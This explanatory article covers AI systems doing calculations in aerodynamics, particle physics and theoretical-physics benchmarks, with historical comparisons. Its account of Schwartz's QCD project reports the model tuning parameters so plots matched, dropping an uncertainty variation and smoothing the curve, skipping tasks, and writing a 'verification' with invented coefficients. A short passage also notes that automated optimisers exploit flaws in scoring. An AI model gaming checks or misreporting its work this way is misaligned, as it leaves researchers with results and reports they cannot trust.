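# AI that solves technical problems in physics, chemistry and engineering, and the work left to human scientists

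## How research in mathematical fields is done and what AI takes over

Physicists, chemists and engineers do much of their work in mathematics. They describe a physical system with equations, work out what follows and compare the result with measurements. People used to do the working-out by hand, and later with computer programs that people wrote line by line. Since about 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) systems based on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, code and mathematics, have taken over a growing share of it. They carry out long calculations, write proofs, set up simulations and search for designs. Most of these systems come from AI companies rather than the universities and industrial firms that use them. How much this changes a field depends on what else its research involves.

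### The steps of a project: the airflow over a wing

A project in an applied field usually has seven steps, and researchers often return to earlier ones. They choose a question, build a model of the physical system, turn the model into a well-posed problem, solve it, verify the answer, test the answer against real-world data, and use it.

The NACA 0012 is a symmetrical wing cross-section that aerodynamicists have studied for decades. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) lists the wingtips of two Cessna aircraft and the blades of several helicopters among its uses. An engineer might ask how much lift this section gives as its nose tilts up into the wind, and at what angle the lift collapses, which pilots call a stall. Choosing this question already takes judgement, since the engineer could have asked about noise or ice instead.

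The engineer then builds a model. Air consists of molecules, but the engineer treats it as a continuous fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the motion of a fluid with friction. The engineer also assumes that the wing is infinitely long, which makes the flow two-dimensional, and replaces the small eddies of turbulence with an averaged formula called a turbulence model. Any of these simplifications may be wrong, and doing the later mathematics correctly will not reveal the error.

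A well-posed problem is a question stated precisely enough that people can tell whether an answer is right or wrong. (Mathematicians also use the term more narrowly, for equations whose solution exists, is unique and changes only slightly when the inputs do.) *2DN00*, a page on the Turbulence Modeling Resource, a public reference site that grew out of NASA's Langley Research Center, specifies this wing's shape with a formula and sets the speed at 0.15 times the speed of sound and the Reynolds number at six million. The Reynolds number compares the air's momentum with its viscosity. The page also alters the original formula slightly so that the rear edge closes to a point. With these details fixed, an engineer can ask for the lift coefficient at ten degrees and expect a number. The coefficient is the lift divided by the wing's area and the pressure of the oncoming air.

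There are two ordinary ways to get the number. The first is a formula for thin wings at small angles, given in NASA's *Effects of Inclination on Lift Interactive*, in which the lift coefficient is 2π times the angle in radians. Ten degrees is 0.1745 radians, so the formula gives about 1.10. The second is to divide the air around the wing into a fine grid and have a computer solve the equations approximately at every point. The Turbulence Modeling Resource's *2D NACA 0012 Airfoil Validation Case* collects results from seven such programs, from NASA, Stanford, Boeing and elsewhere, all using the same turbulence model. At ten degrees, their results range from 1.089 to 1.100.

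That agreement, within 1% on lift, is a form of verification. Engineers use the word only for checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and call comparison with measurements validation. Other scientists often use verification more broadly, for all the work of establishing that a result is correct, by recalculation, formal proof, simulation or experiment. The site's curators still call the seven results "representative" rather than "truth", because nobody refined the grids thoroughly for this case.

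Computed answers can be checked against wind tunnel measurements. *Effects of Independent Variation of Mach and Reynolds Numbers* (Ladson, 1988) reports measurements that researchers at Langley made in late 1975 on a solid aluminium model with 81 pressure holes. The table compares one of those runs with the two kinds of computed answer.

| Angle in the tunnel | Thin-wing formula | Seven simulations (at 10° and 15°) | Measured lift coefficient |
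|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12° | 1.11 | 1.09–1.10 | 1.07 |
| 15.26° | 1.67 | 1.54–1.56 | 1.51 |
| 17.13° | 1.88 | – | 1.61 |
| 18.02° | 1.98 | – | 1.00 |

Between 17 and 18 degrees the real wing stalls and loses more than a third of its lift, while the lift predicted by the formula keeps rising, to twice the measured value. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula omits the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface, which breaks away from the wing at high angles. Simulations include this layer and are much more accurate, but the site's curators ran only one program near the stall and advise reading its curve qualitatively. NASA says the stall point is very difficult to predict mathematically and that engineers usually find it in a wind tunnel.

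The wind tunnel measurements have problems too. Ladson suspected that the tunnel's air had become more turbulent since the 1940s, because freezing had repeatedly damaged the heat exchanger. Wrapping a strip of grit around the wing's front edge, a standard way of making the surface layer turbulent, cut the maximum lift by about 25%. According to the Turbulence Modeling Resource, the flow in a real tunnel is no longer two-dimensional near the stall, so the experiment and the simulation describe slightly different flows. Somebody has to decide which measurement is a fair comparison for the simulation before a designer can use the stall angle to set a safe landing speed.

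### What each kind of evidence establishes

A proof shows that a statement holds in every case its assumptions cover. The 2π rule, for example, can be proved for an idealised thin wing in frictionless air. Wind tunnel tests can't refute that result, but it can't be used to predict what a real wing does at an angle of attack of 18 degrees. A calculation gives the value for a particular case and is only as reliable as its steps. When the equations are too hard to solve exactly, a simulation gives an approximate value, with errors from both the grid and the model. An experiment records what one object did under one set of conditions, including effects that nobody thought to put in the equations, but doesn't establish how far the result applies to other objects.

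A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of checking proofs by machine to about 1956, when Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon created a programming language and used it to show that a machine could check the proofs in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A machine check removes doubt about the steps, but it cannot confirm that the formal statement is the one the researcher meant or that its assumptions fit the physical system.

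In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) emphasizes this gap by comparing mathematics to chess. He argues that both follow formal rules, so machines that are good at applying rules were bound to do well at them, whereas the rest of science has to act on the physical world and observe the result. He adds that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the record of earlier attempts. The contrast is sound, but it doesn't put physics and engineering out of AI's reach, because most projects in applied fields, including the wing project, begin and end with the physical world and have rule-governed mathematics in the middle.

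*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), recommends using simulations to discard weak ideas before anyone pays for an experiment, but not to replace experiments. One reason it gives is that an automated system told to maximise a score is good at finding solutions that exploit flaws in the scoring. For example, a program that searched for high-lift wings using a simulator that is unreliable near the stall might well return shapes that produce high lift only in the simulator.

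### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code, web search or laboratory equipment. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from plain language models by their ability to plan, use tools and keep track of a long series of actions while adapting to reach a goal.

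AI coding agents can set up and run airflow simulations in OpenFOAM, a free simulation package, because it takes its instructions as text files. A researcher describes the flow in words. The agent writes the files that define the shape, grid and conditions, then starts the run. If the run crashes, the agent reads the error log, edits the files and tries again. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, found that general-purpose coding agents could correctly run a range of simulations once told to start from existing tutorial cases and use the logs to fix errors. When a task needed a new shape and grid, the outcome depended heavily on which language model the agent used.

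A simulation can run to the end and still be bad, so *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately grades whether the run finished, whether its numerics are sound and whether it delivers the quantity the user asked for. For the wing, a run could pass the first test and still report a lift coefficient of 1.98 at 18 degrees.

Agents of this kind take a project from the written problem to the computed answer and do some of the checking. Jimenez and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time spent reading literature, writing analysis code and running numerical experiments, though physical experiments will often still limit how fast a project moves. They also hold that framing a meaningful question and recognising when a result matters will remain human work. They base this on the history of physics from Newton to Einstein, which is weaker support than a measurement would be, and their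 own essay describes agents that propose hypotheses.

### Why a faster step is not a faster project

A bottleneck is the step in a process that limits total output however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which solving the mathematical problem takes 60, and an AI agent makes the solving 20 times faster. Those 60 days become 3, the other 40 stay as they were, and the project takes 43 days. It has become 100/43, or about 2.3, times faster. In general, if a step takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

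overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If solving takes a fraction *p* = 0.6 of a 100-day project, even an instantaneous solver leaves 40 days of work, so speeding up that step can make the project at most 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

After the change, solving takes only 7% of the time. A perfect solver would save three more days, while halving the remaining 40 days would save 20 and bring the overall speed-up to about 4.3. If checking the machine's output adds 15 days, the project takes 58 days and the speed-up falls to 1.7. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that researchers go on doing the same projects. Faster solving may lead them to take on problems they would never have started, but those problems need testing too. Tomašev and colleagues expect the backlog to move to laboratory testing as the cost of producing a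 hypothesis approaches zero.

The same reasoning applies to people's skills. A skill is a substitute for AI if demand for it falls when AI gets cheaper, and a complement if demand rises. Skill at the step that AI now does cheaply tends to be a substitute, while skill at the new bottleneck tends to be a complement, though economic models of research add conditions.

### Two earlier rounds of automation

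*When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes how five women formed the first computing pool at Langley in 1935, when "computer" was a job title. They took over arithmetic from the engineers. They read pressures off photographs of wind-tunnel gauges, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the results. According to a 1942 document, they did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. By 1946 Langley had trained about 400 computers. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600.

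Langley acquired an electronic computer in 1947, and a group of the women under Sara Bullock programmed it. Demand for hand calculation eventually fell, and the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* notes that jobs were at risk. Dorothy Vaughan, who led the segregated unit of African-American computers until 1958, moved to electronic computing and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, according to NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan*. Katherine Johnson became known for verifying the electronic machines' results. Christine Darden, hired as a computer in 1967, had still not been promoted after five years; she transferred to research on sonic booms, earned a doctorate and became an engineer. These are the careers that people remembered, and although McLennan and Gainer say that many of the women stayed for the long term, they give no count of those who left. The hand work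 itself did disappear, and when Langley tested the NACA 0012 in 1975, a computer-controlled system recorded the pressures on magnetic tape, which was used directly in the analysis.

Computers took on algebra after arithmetic. Schoonschip, a program that the physicist Martinus Veltman wrote to manipulate long formulas, first ran in December 1963, as Veltman and Williams recall in *Schoonschip '91*. A 1966 conference paper was entitled "Grad Assistant", and Corless and colleagues explain that the program was meant to replace the graduate student who did a researcher's drudge computations. The first published use of another system, REDUCE, reported doing six months of human work in fifteen minutes of computer time. That is roughly a four-thousand-fold speed-up in working hours, but particle physics as a whole did not speed up by that much. Physicists moved on to more accurate approximations,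 which needed many more terms, and spent their effort on integrals that the programs could not do and on writing better programs. Corless and colleagues estimate that computer algebra now has about a million dedicated users, but it has not replaced graduate students.

In both rounds, a person had to specify the procedure before the machine could follow it. An AI agent often works out the procedure itself, so the reassuring parts of this history may not repeat.

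One calculation from that period shows how different people and programs can contribute to a single result. Physicists wanted to know whether quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, correctly predicts the size of the Lamb shift, a small gap between two energy levels of hydrogen. Maximilliano Soto worked out seven correction terms by hand in 1966, and at first nobody repeated the work. In 1970 Thomas Appelquist and Stanley Brodsky redid it with the program REDUCE and got a different value, which matched the newest measurements. Other groups then confirmed the new value with another program, Schoonschip, and physicists came to trust both the theory and the programs more. A fair account of this result, or of any result that involves AI, has to say who posed the problem, who solved it, who checked it, and what changed in practice.

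## Particle physics calculations done under an expert's direction

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, had an AI model carry out a research calculation in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on the company's website, Schwartz (2026) says he chose the sort of problem he would give a second-year graduate student. The method existed, the goal was clear, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself, so he could tell when an answer was wrong.

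### The problem: a cliff in a curve

When an electron collides with its antiparticle, a positron, the pair can turn into a quark and an antiquark. These fly apart and produce narrow sprays of particles, which physicists call jets. Sometimes one of the quarks also emits a gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, and a third jet appears. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of all this debris. For massless particles with momenta *p*ᵢ, separated by angles θᵢⱼ, it is

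C = 3 × (sum over all pairs of |*p*ᵢ| |*p*ⱼ| sin² θᵢⱼ) / (sum of all |*p*ₖ|)².

Two jets in opposite directions give C = 0, because the sine of 180 degrees is zero. With three equal jets at 120 degrees to one another, each of the three pairs contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/12. The contributions add up to 1/4, and C is three times that sum, or 3/4. Three particles can't give a higher value, but particles spread evenly in all directions give C = 1.

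Nobody can solve QCD exactly, so physicists expand the answer in powers of the strong coupling, which is about 0.12 at the energies of past electron–positron colliders. The first term covers events with three particles. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the paper that came out of the project, explains that the curve this term predicts for the C-parameter keeps a finite height up to C = 3/4 and then drops to zero. Physicists call this edge a Sudakov shoulder.

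The second term adds a fourth particle, which can push C past the edge. A particle that pushes C only slightly past the edge must have very little energy or travel almost parallel to a jet, and in QCD such emissions are extremely likely. The second term therefore contains the squared logarithm of the distance from the edge. This grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so the calculation predicts an infinite spike that no detector would record. Later terms contain higher powers of the logarithm, so calculating one or two more of them doesn't remove the spike.

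Resummation adds up the largest logarithms from every term in the expansion at once. If one keeps only the very largest at each order, the height of the curve just above the edge, as a fraction of its height just below, is

*x* − *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 − … = 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* ≈ 0.106 (ln *c*)²

and *c* is 8/3 of the distance C − 3/4. At *c* = 0.01 the first term alone gives 2.3, while the whole series gives 0.9. At a *c* of one millionth, the first term gives 20 and the whole series gives 1.0, so the two sides of the curve meet and the spike disappears.

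Catani and Webber had identified this shoulder and summed the largest logarithms long before. Schwartz wanted to sum the next-largest set too, using a method that he, Bhattacharya and Zhang had developed for two similar quantities. The method depends on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into one factor for the initial collision, one for each jet and one for the low-energy radiation between the jets. Physicists calculate the factors separately and then combine them, so an error in the formula affects every later step.

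### Three days to a draft, and much longer to correct it

Schwartz first asked each of the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then tried supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using only text prompts. His rules barred him from editing files or pasting in his own calculations, but he could paste in work that he had obtained from OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, also using only text prompts.

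The three models each drafted a plan and merged the best parts, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in a separate file, summarized each stage, and reread its summaries before going on. Schwartz found that this worked much better than one long conversation, because the model could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in its context. Claude went through the stages in about two and a half hours, leaving the numerical work for later. It then compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates collisions, and after some trouble with factors of two it produced plots in which the theory matched the simulation. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional.

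When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the mistakes behind the mismatch. Theorists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying several arbitrary energy scales in the calculation and seeing how much the answer changes. The plot with uncertainties was worse, because Claude had left out one of these variations, which it judged too large, and then smoothed the curve. A match between theory and simulation is evidence only if nobody has tuned the theory to produce it, so the plots had established very little.

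The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to establish that it was the problem. He then told Claude in one short prompt that its treatment of the radiation along the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated the results.

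Claude also did not identify which tests to apply to its own work, so Schwartz had to name checks that are routine in the field. One was that the answer must not depend on the arbitrary reference energy used in the calculation. Another was that the resummed formula, when expanded again, must reproduce the ordinary terms. Every check exposed bugs, and Claude carried out each one in about five minutes. Schwartz thinks a student new to such a check might need two weeks.

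| Error in Claude's work | Who caught it |
|---|---|
| Skipped 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage | Schwartz |
| Tuned parameters so that plots agreed | Schwartz, by questioning a term that looked wrong |
| Left out part of the uncertainty and smoothed the curve | Schwartz |
| Copied the factorization formula from another system | Schwartz, after hours of work |
| Wrote a "verification" with invented coefficients | Schwartz |
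| Assumed that low-energy radiation changes C linearly, when the effect is quadratic | Claude, after Schwartz told it to start again; GPT solved the integral |
| Mishandled a standard subtraction, leaving a stray log(4π) | Schwartz; Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed it |

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations before checking them himself. He reports that the models caught one another's errors but doesn't list them. The cross-checking saved him work, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found terms that all three had missed. Models that learn from much the same textbooks and papers can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checks.

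Getting the results right took about a week. By the end, Claude had gone through 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and more than 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine. The finished paper has a new factorization formula, and its prediction has no spike. One error remains in the version dated 7 January 2026. The formula for C as a sum over pairs of particles starts with 3/2 instead of 3, which would give 3/8 for three equal jets instead of the correct 3/4. The paper's main definition and the three-particle formula it uses to derive the shoulder both give 3/4.

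The practical effect has been modest so far. According to the paper, collider data are sparse near this shoulder. For a related quantity, the heavy jet mass, the shoulder reaches into the range that physicists use to measure the strong coupling, and resummation matters more there. Schwartz says that other physicists are using the paper and that a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data. He values the paper more for the method than for the physics.

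Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student, and concludes that Claude sped up his research tenfold. Three to five months is about 13 to 22 weeks, so finishing in two weeks was between six and eleven times faster than working alone. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and nobody timed the same calculation done without AI. Schwartz also picked a problem that suited the experiment and knew the field well enough to find the bad formula. A less experienced user might have stopped on the third day with a polished draft that contained a wrong result.

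### A formula for gluons

Two months later, physicists working with OpenAI used AI for a narrower part of a project. They were studying scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. A gluon can spin in either of two directions relative to its motion, which physicists label plus and minus. When exactly two gluons are minus, the simplest approximation to the amplitude reduces to one short expression, which Parke and Taylor found in 1986. The usual method instead adds up many terms, and their number grows rapidly as gluons are added. According to textbooks, the amplitude is zero when only one gluon is minus.

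Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in the textbook argument that these amplitudes vanish. The argument relies on a mathematical choice that can't be made when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, which the paper calls half-collinear. This arrangement can produce a nonzero single-minus amplitude in a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time and two of space, or if the momenta are complex numbers, but not in ordinary spacetime. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) reviews why these amplitudes normally vanish and notes the half-collinear case as an exception.

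The next step was to calculate the amplitudes. For four gluons, the amplitude is half the sum of two products of plus or minus signs, but for six gluons it has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a compact formula for any number of gluons in one special region of momenta, where the amplitude is always +1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. The physicists checked it by hand against a standard recursive method and confirmed that it satisfies several conditions that any such amplitude must meet, which is not obvious from the formula itself.

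Jakub Krys, who wrote a PhD thesis on amplitudes of this kind, tried to separate the human and machine contributions in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. He credits the people with noticing the loophole, both with finding the special region and simplifying the formulas, and the AI with most or all of the proof. According to OpenAI's announcement, the proof took roughly 12 hours. Krys doubts he could have found the proof without a lot of help. But OpenAI didn't publish the transcripts for this paper, so nobody outside the project can tell how many hints the models received. When Krys gave the textbook argument to Claude Opus 4.6, it found the flaw only after he hinted where to look.

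The physicists therefore gave the AI less direction than Schwartz did, but the task was smaller. They had chosen the question, found the loophole and worked out examples before a model guessed the pattern. Such a guess is also easier to check than a 20-page derivation, since physicists can compare it with a direct calculation for five or six gluons.

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), a follow-up, extends the idea to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Krys reports that the physicists essentially gave the model the first paper and asked it to generalise. He thinks experts would have needed weeks or months for this. *Gluons and Knots* (2026) has since cited the gluon result, and its references include a formalisation in the proof language Lean. These results concern the structure of the theory, and experimenters can't test them directly because the special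 momenta don't occur in a collider.

### Nine loops from one prompt

By the autumn of 2026, newer models could do much longer calculations with much less help. The best example began with a challenge in an August blog post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026). In it, Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on scattering amplitudes, said he would start to worry when AI solved one of the field's big outstanding problems with the computing power available to an academic. One of his examples was the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory.

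Loops are successive corrections to the simplest approximation, each making the answer more precise and the calculation far larger. N=4 super-Yang–Mills is a more symmetric relative of QCD that doesn't describe the real world, but physicists use it to develop and test methods. Physicists had reached eight loops by exploiting an unexpected relation between this amplitude and another quantity in the theory, as Dixon and Li (2026) describe in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*. Von Hippel thought researchers knew in principle how to calculate nine loops but lacked the computing power.

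About a month later, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had done it. Von Hippel described this in a guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), with an addendum by Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory, who helped set the earlier records. Zhang Mengran gives the details in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The physicists used Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, through Anthropic's Claude Science system. They described the problem in one sentence, then asked only for a progress report every few hours. The run took several days.

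Claude used an established method called the bootstrap. The method starts with a very large set of functions that could make up the answer, rather than adding up the contributions one by one. It then applies conditions from the laws of physics, each of which rules out some combinations, until one remains. Claude did this by two separate routes, and their more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients matched. According to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), one part of the answer has 30 billion terms when written out. Dixon verified the result independently, and the files are public, so other specialists can test it.

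Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. In a later post, *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), von Hippel estimates that at least 90% of the computing bill went on running the language model and the rest on the calculation. A person who wrote the code would have used about a tenth of the computing power, but would have had to spend time writing it. He says that Anthropic paid him for the guest post and that he hasn't seen the model's logs. He had no particular reason for suspicion, and since the model is public, he expects other scientists to find out soon if the company exaggerated.

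The result is less surprising than the dare suggests, because von Hippel had overestimated the difficulty. He had assumed that nine loops would need a new technique to get around the lack of computing power, but the known recipe, refined over several papers, was enough. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. The calculation is therefore little evidence about whether AI can make a breakthrough that redefines a field. It does show that a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now hand over a long calculation of the kind that used to occupy specialists. Dixon's group, for example, took from 2011 to 2023 to get from three loops to eight.

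Schwartz had to steer Opus 4.5 through every stage, while Fable 5.1 worked for days from a one-sentence prompt. Better models probably explain much of the difference, but the problems also differed. The nine-loop calculation had a published recipe and strict conditions that most wrong answers would violate. Schwartz's project required a new formula, and a wrong one could still produce a convincing plot. Giving a current model the C-parameter problem under the original rules would be a fair test of how much the models have improved.

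Schwartz now chooses problems differently, by letting Claude look for ones that suit it (*Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz, October 2026). That led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, so Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so he brought in specialists to steer the work towards questions that matter in their fields.

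## Fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics

The nine-loop calculation shows that an agent can do a long calculation correctly, but not how often, because people tend to publish the attempts that worked. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers, can give a success rate. Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so that the model couldn't have memorized the answer. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems. In October, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) published 50 of them in *TheoPhysEval*, with the results of five AI agents.

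### Where the problems came from

The organisers asked specialists for problems related to current research, with a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. This excluded most ongoing work, since physicists want to publish that themselves. Some contributors used a result from their notes that they had never bothered to write up. More often, contributors changed something in one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. The contributor could adapt existing code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation.

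Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. Their answers are new and sometimes publishable, but can be found with known techniques. Until recently, some of the problems would have made good first projects for students. Without AI, a leading specialist could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

The set ranges from fluid flow and bacterial viruses to quantum gravity. The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise, but did not discard those that AI could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of difficult calculations rather than problems selected to make AI fail. Disproportionately many problems come from people the organisers knew and from fields such as quantum field theory, which naturally produce hard calculations with checkable answers.

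Physicists usually give such answers as formulas, which are hard for a computer to grade because the same formula can take many forms and different people use different symbols. A language model could check whether two formulas agree, but it would make mistakes, so the organisers asked for numbers. One problem concerns axions, hypothetical particles that can turn into light inside a solid. The answer was originally a formula for the conversion rate. The final version specifies the interaction strength, the refractive index and the axion's speed, and the solver must calculate the rate at two particular masses. An agent is unlikely to get such numbers right by luck, but a correct number doesn't guarantee a correct derivation. The organisers say only that the best agent "often" gets the intermediate physics right too.

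Every agent attempted the 50 problems under two conditions. In one it could search the web and run its own code, as a working physicist would, and in the other it could only run code. It received no hints and usually had eight hours. To save time and money, the organisers ran each agent only once per condition, so luck accounts for some of the differences in score.

### One problem in detail

One problem is to find the Page time of a black string. A black hole gives off radiation that is entangled with what remains inside, or correlated with it in a way that only quantum theory allows. Entropy, which measures this entanglement, grows at first but can't grow forever if the black hole doesn't destroy information. The Page time is when the growth stops.

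Theorists calculate this entropy with holography, which relates a quantum system to gravity in a spacetime with one more dimension. The entropy is proportional to the area of a surface in the larger spacetime. In this problem that spacetime has four dimensions and contains a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra direction, and two sheets called branes, each tilted by π/10, or 18 degrees. Two surfaces compete, and the one with the smaller area gives the entropy. Both start from a line at the edge of the spacetime called the defect. One ends on a brane, and its area never changes. The other passes through the black string's horizon to a matching line on the far side, and its area grows with time. At the Page time *t*,

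area through the horizon at time *t* = area to the brane.

The solution has four steps.

1. **Find the earlier calculation.** Raju, Andreas Karch and others had solved a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. **Convert it to four dimensions.** Let *u* be the distance from the edge, in units that put the horizon at *u* = 1. The equations contain a factor that falls to zero at the horizon. It is 1 − *u*³ in five dimensions and 1 − *u*² in four. The steepness of this factor at the horizon, divided by 4π, gives the temperature, which is 3/(4π) in five dimensions and 2/(4π) = 1/(2π) in four. The question specifies 1/(2π), so a solver can check the conversion.
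3. **Find the surface that ends on the brane.** No exact formula exists, and the equation breaks down at the ends of the surface. The solver approximates the solution there with a power series and covers the middle by "shooting": guess a starting value, follow the equation numerically, see how far it misses the target, and adjust the guess.
4. **Compare the areas.** Both are infinite, because the surfaces reach the edge of the spacetime, but their difference is finite. The Page time is when the difference is zero.

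Raju needed about a day for this problem, even though he could adapt his own earlier work. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents only a few other experts could have solved it, and would have needed several days. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved it both with and without web search, while Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek failed under both conditions. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas from the earlier paper without converting them. Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake in Schwartz's project, when it copied a factorization formula from another physical system. Without web search, all three failing agents calculated the lengths of curves when the problem called for the areas of surfaces.

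### The scores and the errors in the answer key

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

If the 50 problems are a random sample of such calculations, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. Astra solved three more problems than Opus, but each had only one run, so the difference could be luck. The gap between these two and the other three agents is too large to be luck.

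Astra's score at first looked lower, at nearly 90%. According to Kagan-Kans, the organisers showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The organisers took the disputed solutions back to the experts who had written them, and the experts found subtle errors in their own work. Once they had corrected these, Astra's answers were right in every case but one. Karch, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the wrong solutions. He now has Astra check about one of his old papers a day, and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

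The organisers had reason to recheck a solution only when an agent disagreed with it, so if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. Some contributors also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. Such mistakes are unlikely to change the result much, because most of the answers are long numbers, and two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same one.

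The problem that no agent solved is an inverse problem. It shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms, round coefficients and no derivative above the first. The contributor's equation contains fractional derivatives, which extend differentiating once or twice to differentiating, say, a fifth of a time. It also contains a delay, so the rate of change depends on the value one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues concede that this stretches the phrase "differential equation" and may seem unfair, but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to infer a process from imprecise data and relax their assumptions as they do so. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't find the coefficients. One trick question is little evidence of how well agents solve inverse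 problems, which are common in science but which the set otherwise hardly tests.

Most agents did about as well without web search. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from particular papers, and the agents usually had to supply these themselves. For example, one problem refers to a 2016 paper on black holes, and a person would have to open that paper to understand the notation. Astra and Opus solved the problem without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. The models may also have derived some formulas themselves, and the scores don't show which formulas they recalled and which they derived.

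Web search sometimes made answers worse. Opus found a relevant paper on particles in swirling fluids and used the paper's starting conditions instead of those in the question, a mistake it didn't make offline. GLM did better offline mainly because, with web search, it made a sign error early in a set of four linked problems and carried it through the rest.

### How tests of physics mislead

Mistakes in answer keys are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 502 questions from four well-known physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' own grading marked 250 of its answers wrong. Physicists reviewed all 250 and attributed 143 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 12 to errors by the model.

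Many of the faults are simple. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth resting on top, where each ball has weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer is √6*P*/18. The two are equal, about 0.136*P*, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit. Another question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither a distance nor a speed. A third asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but its reference answer is −√2.

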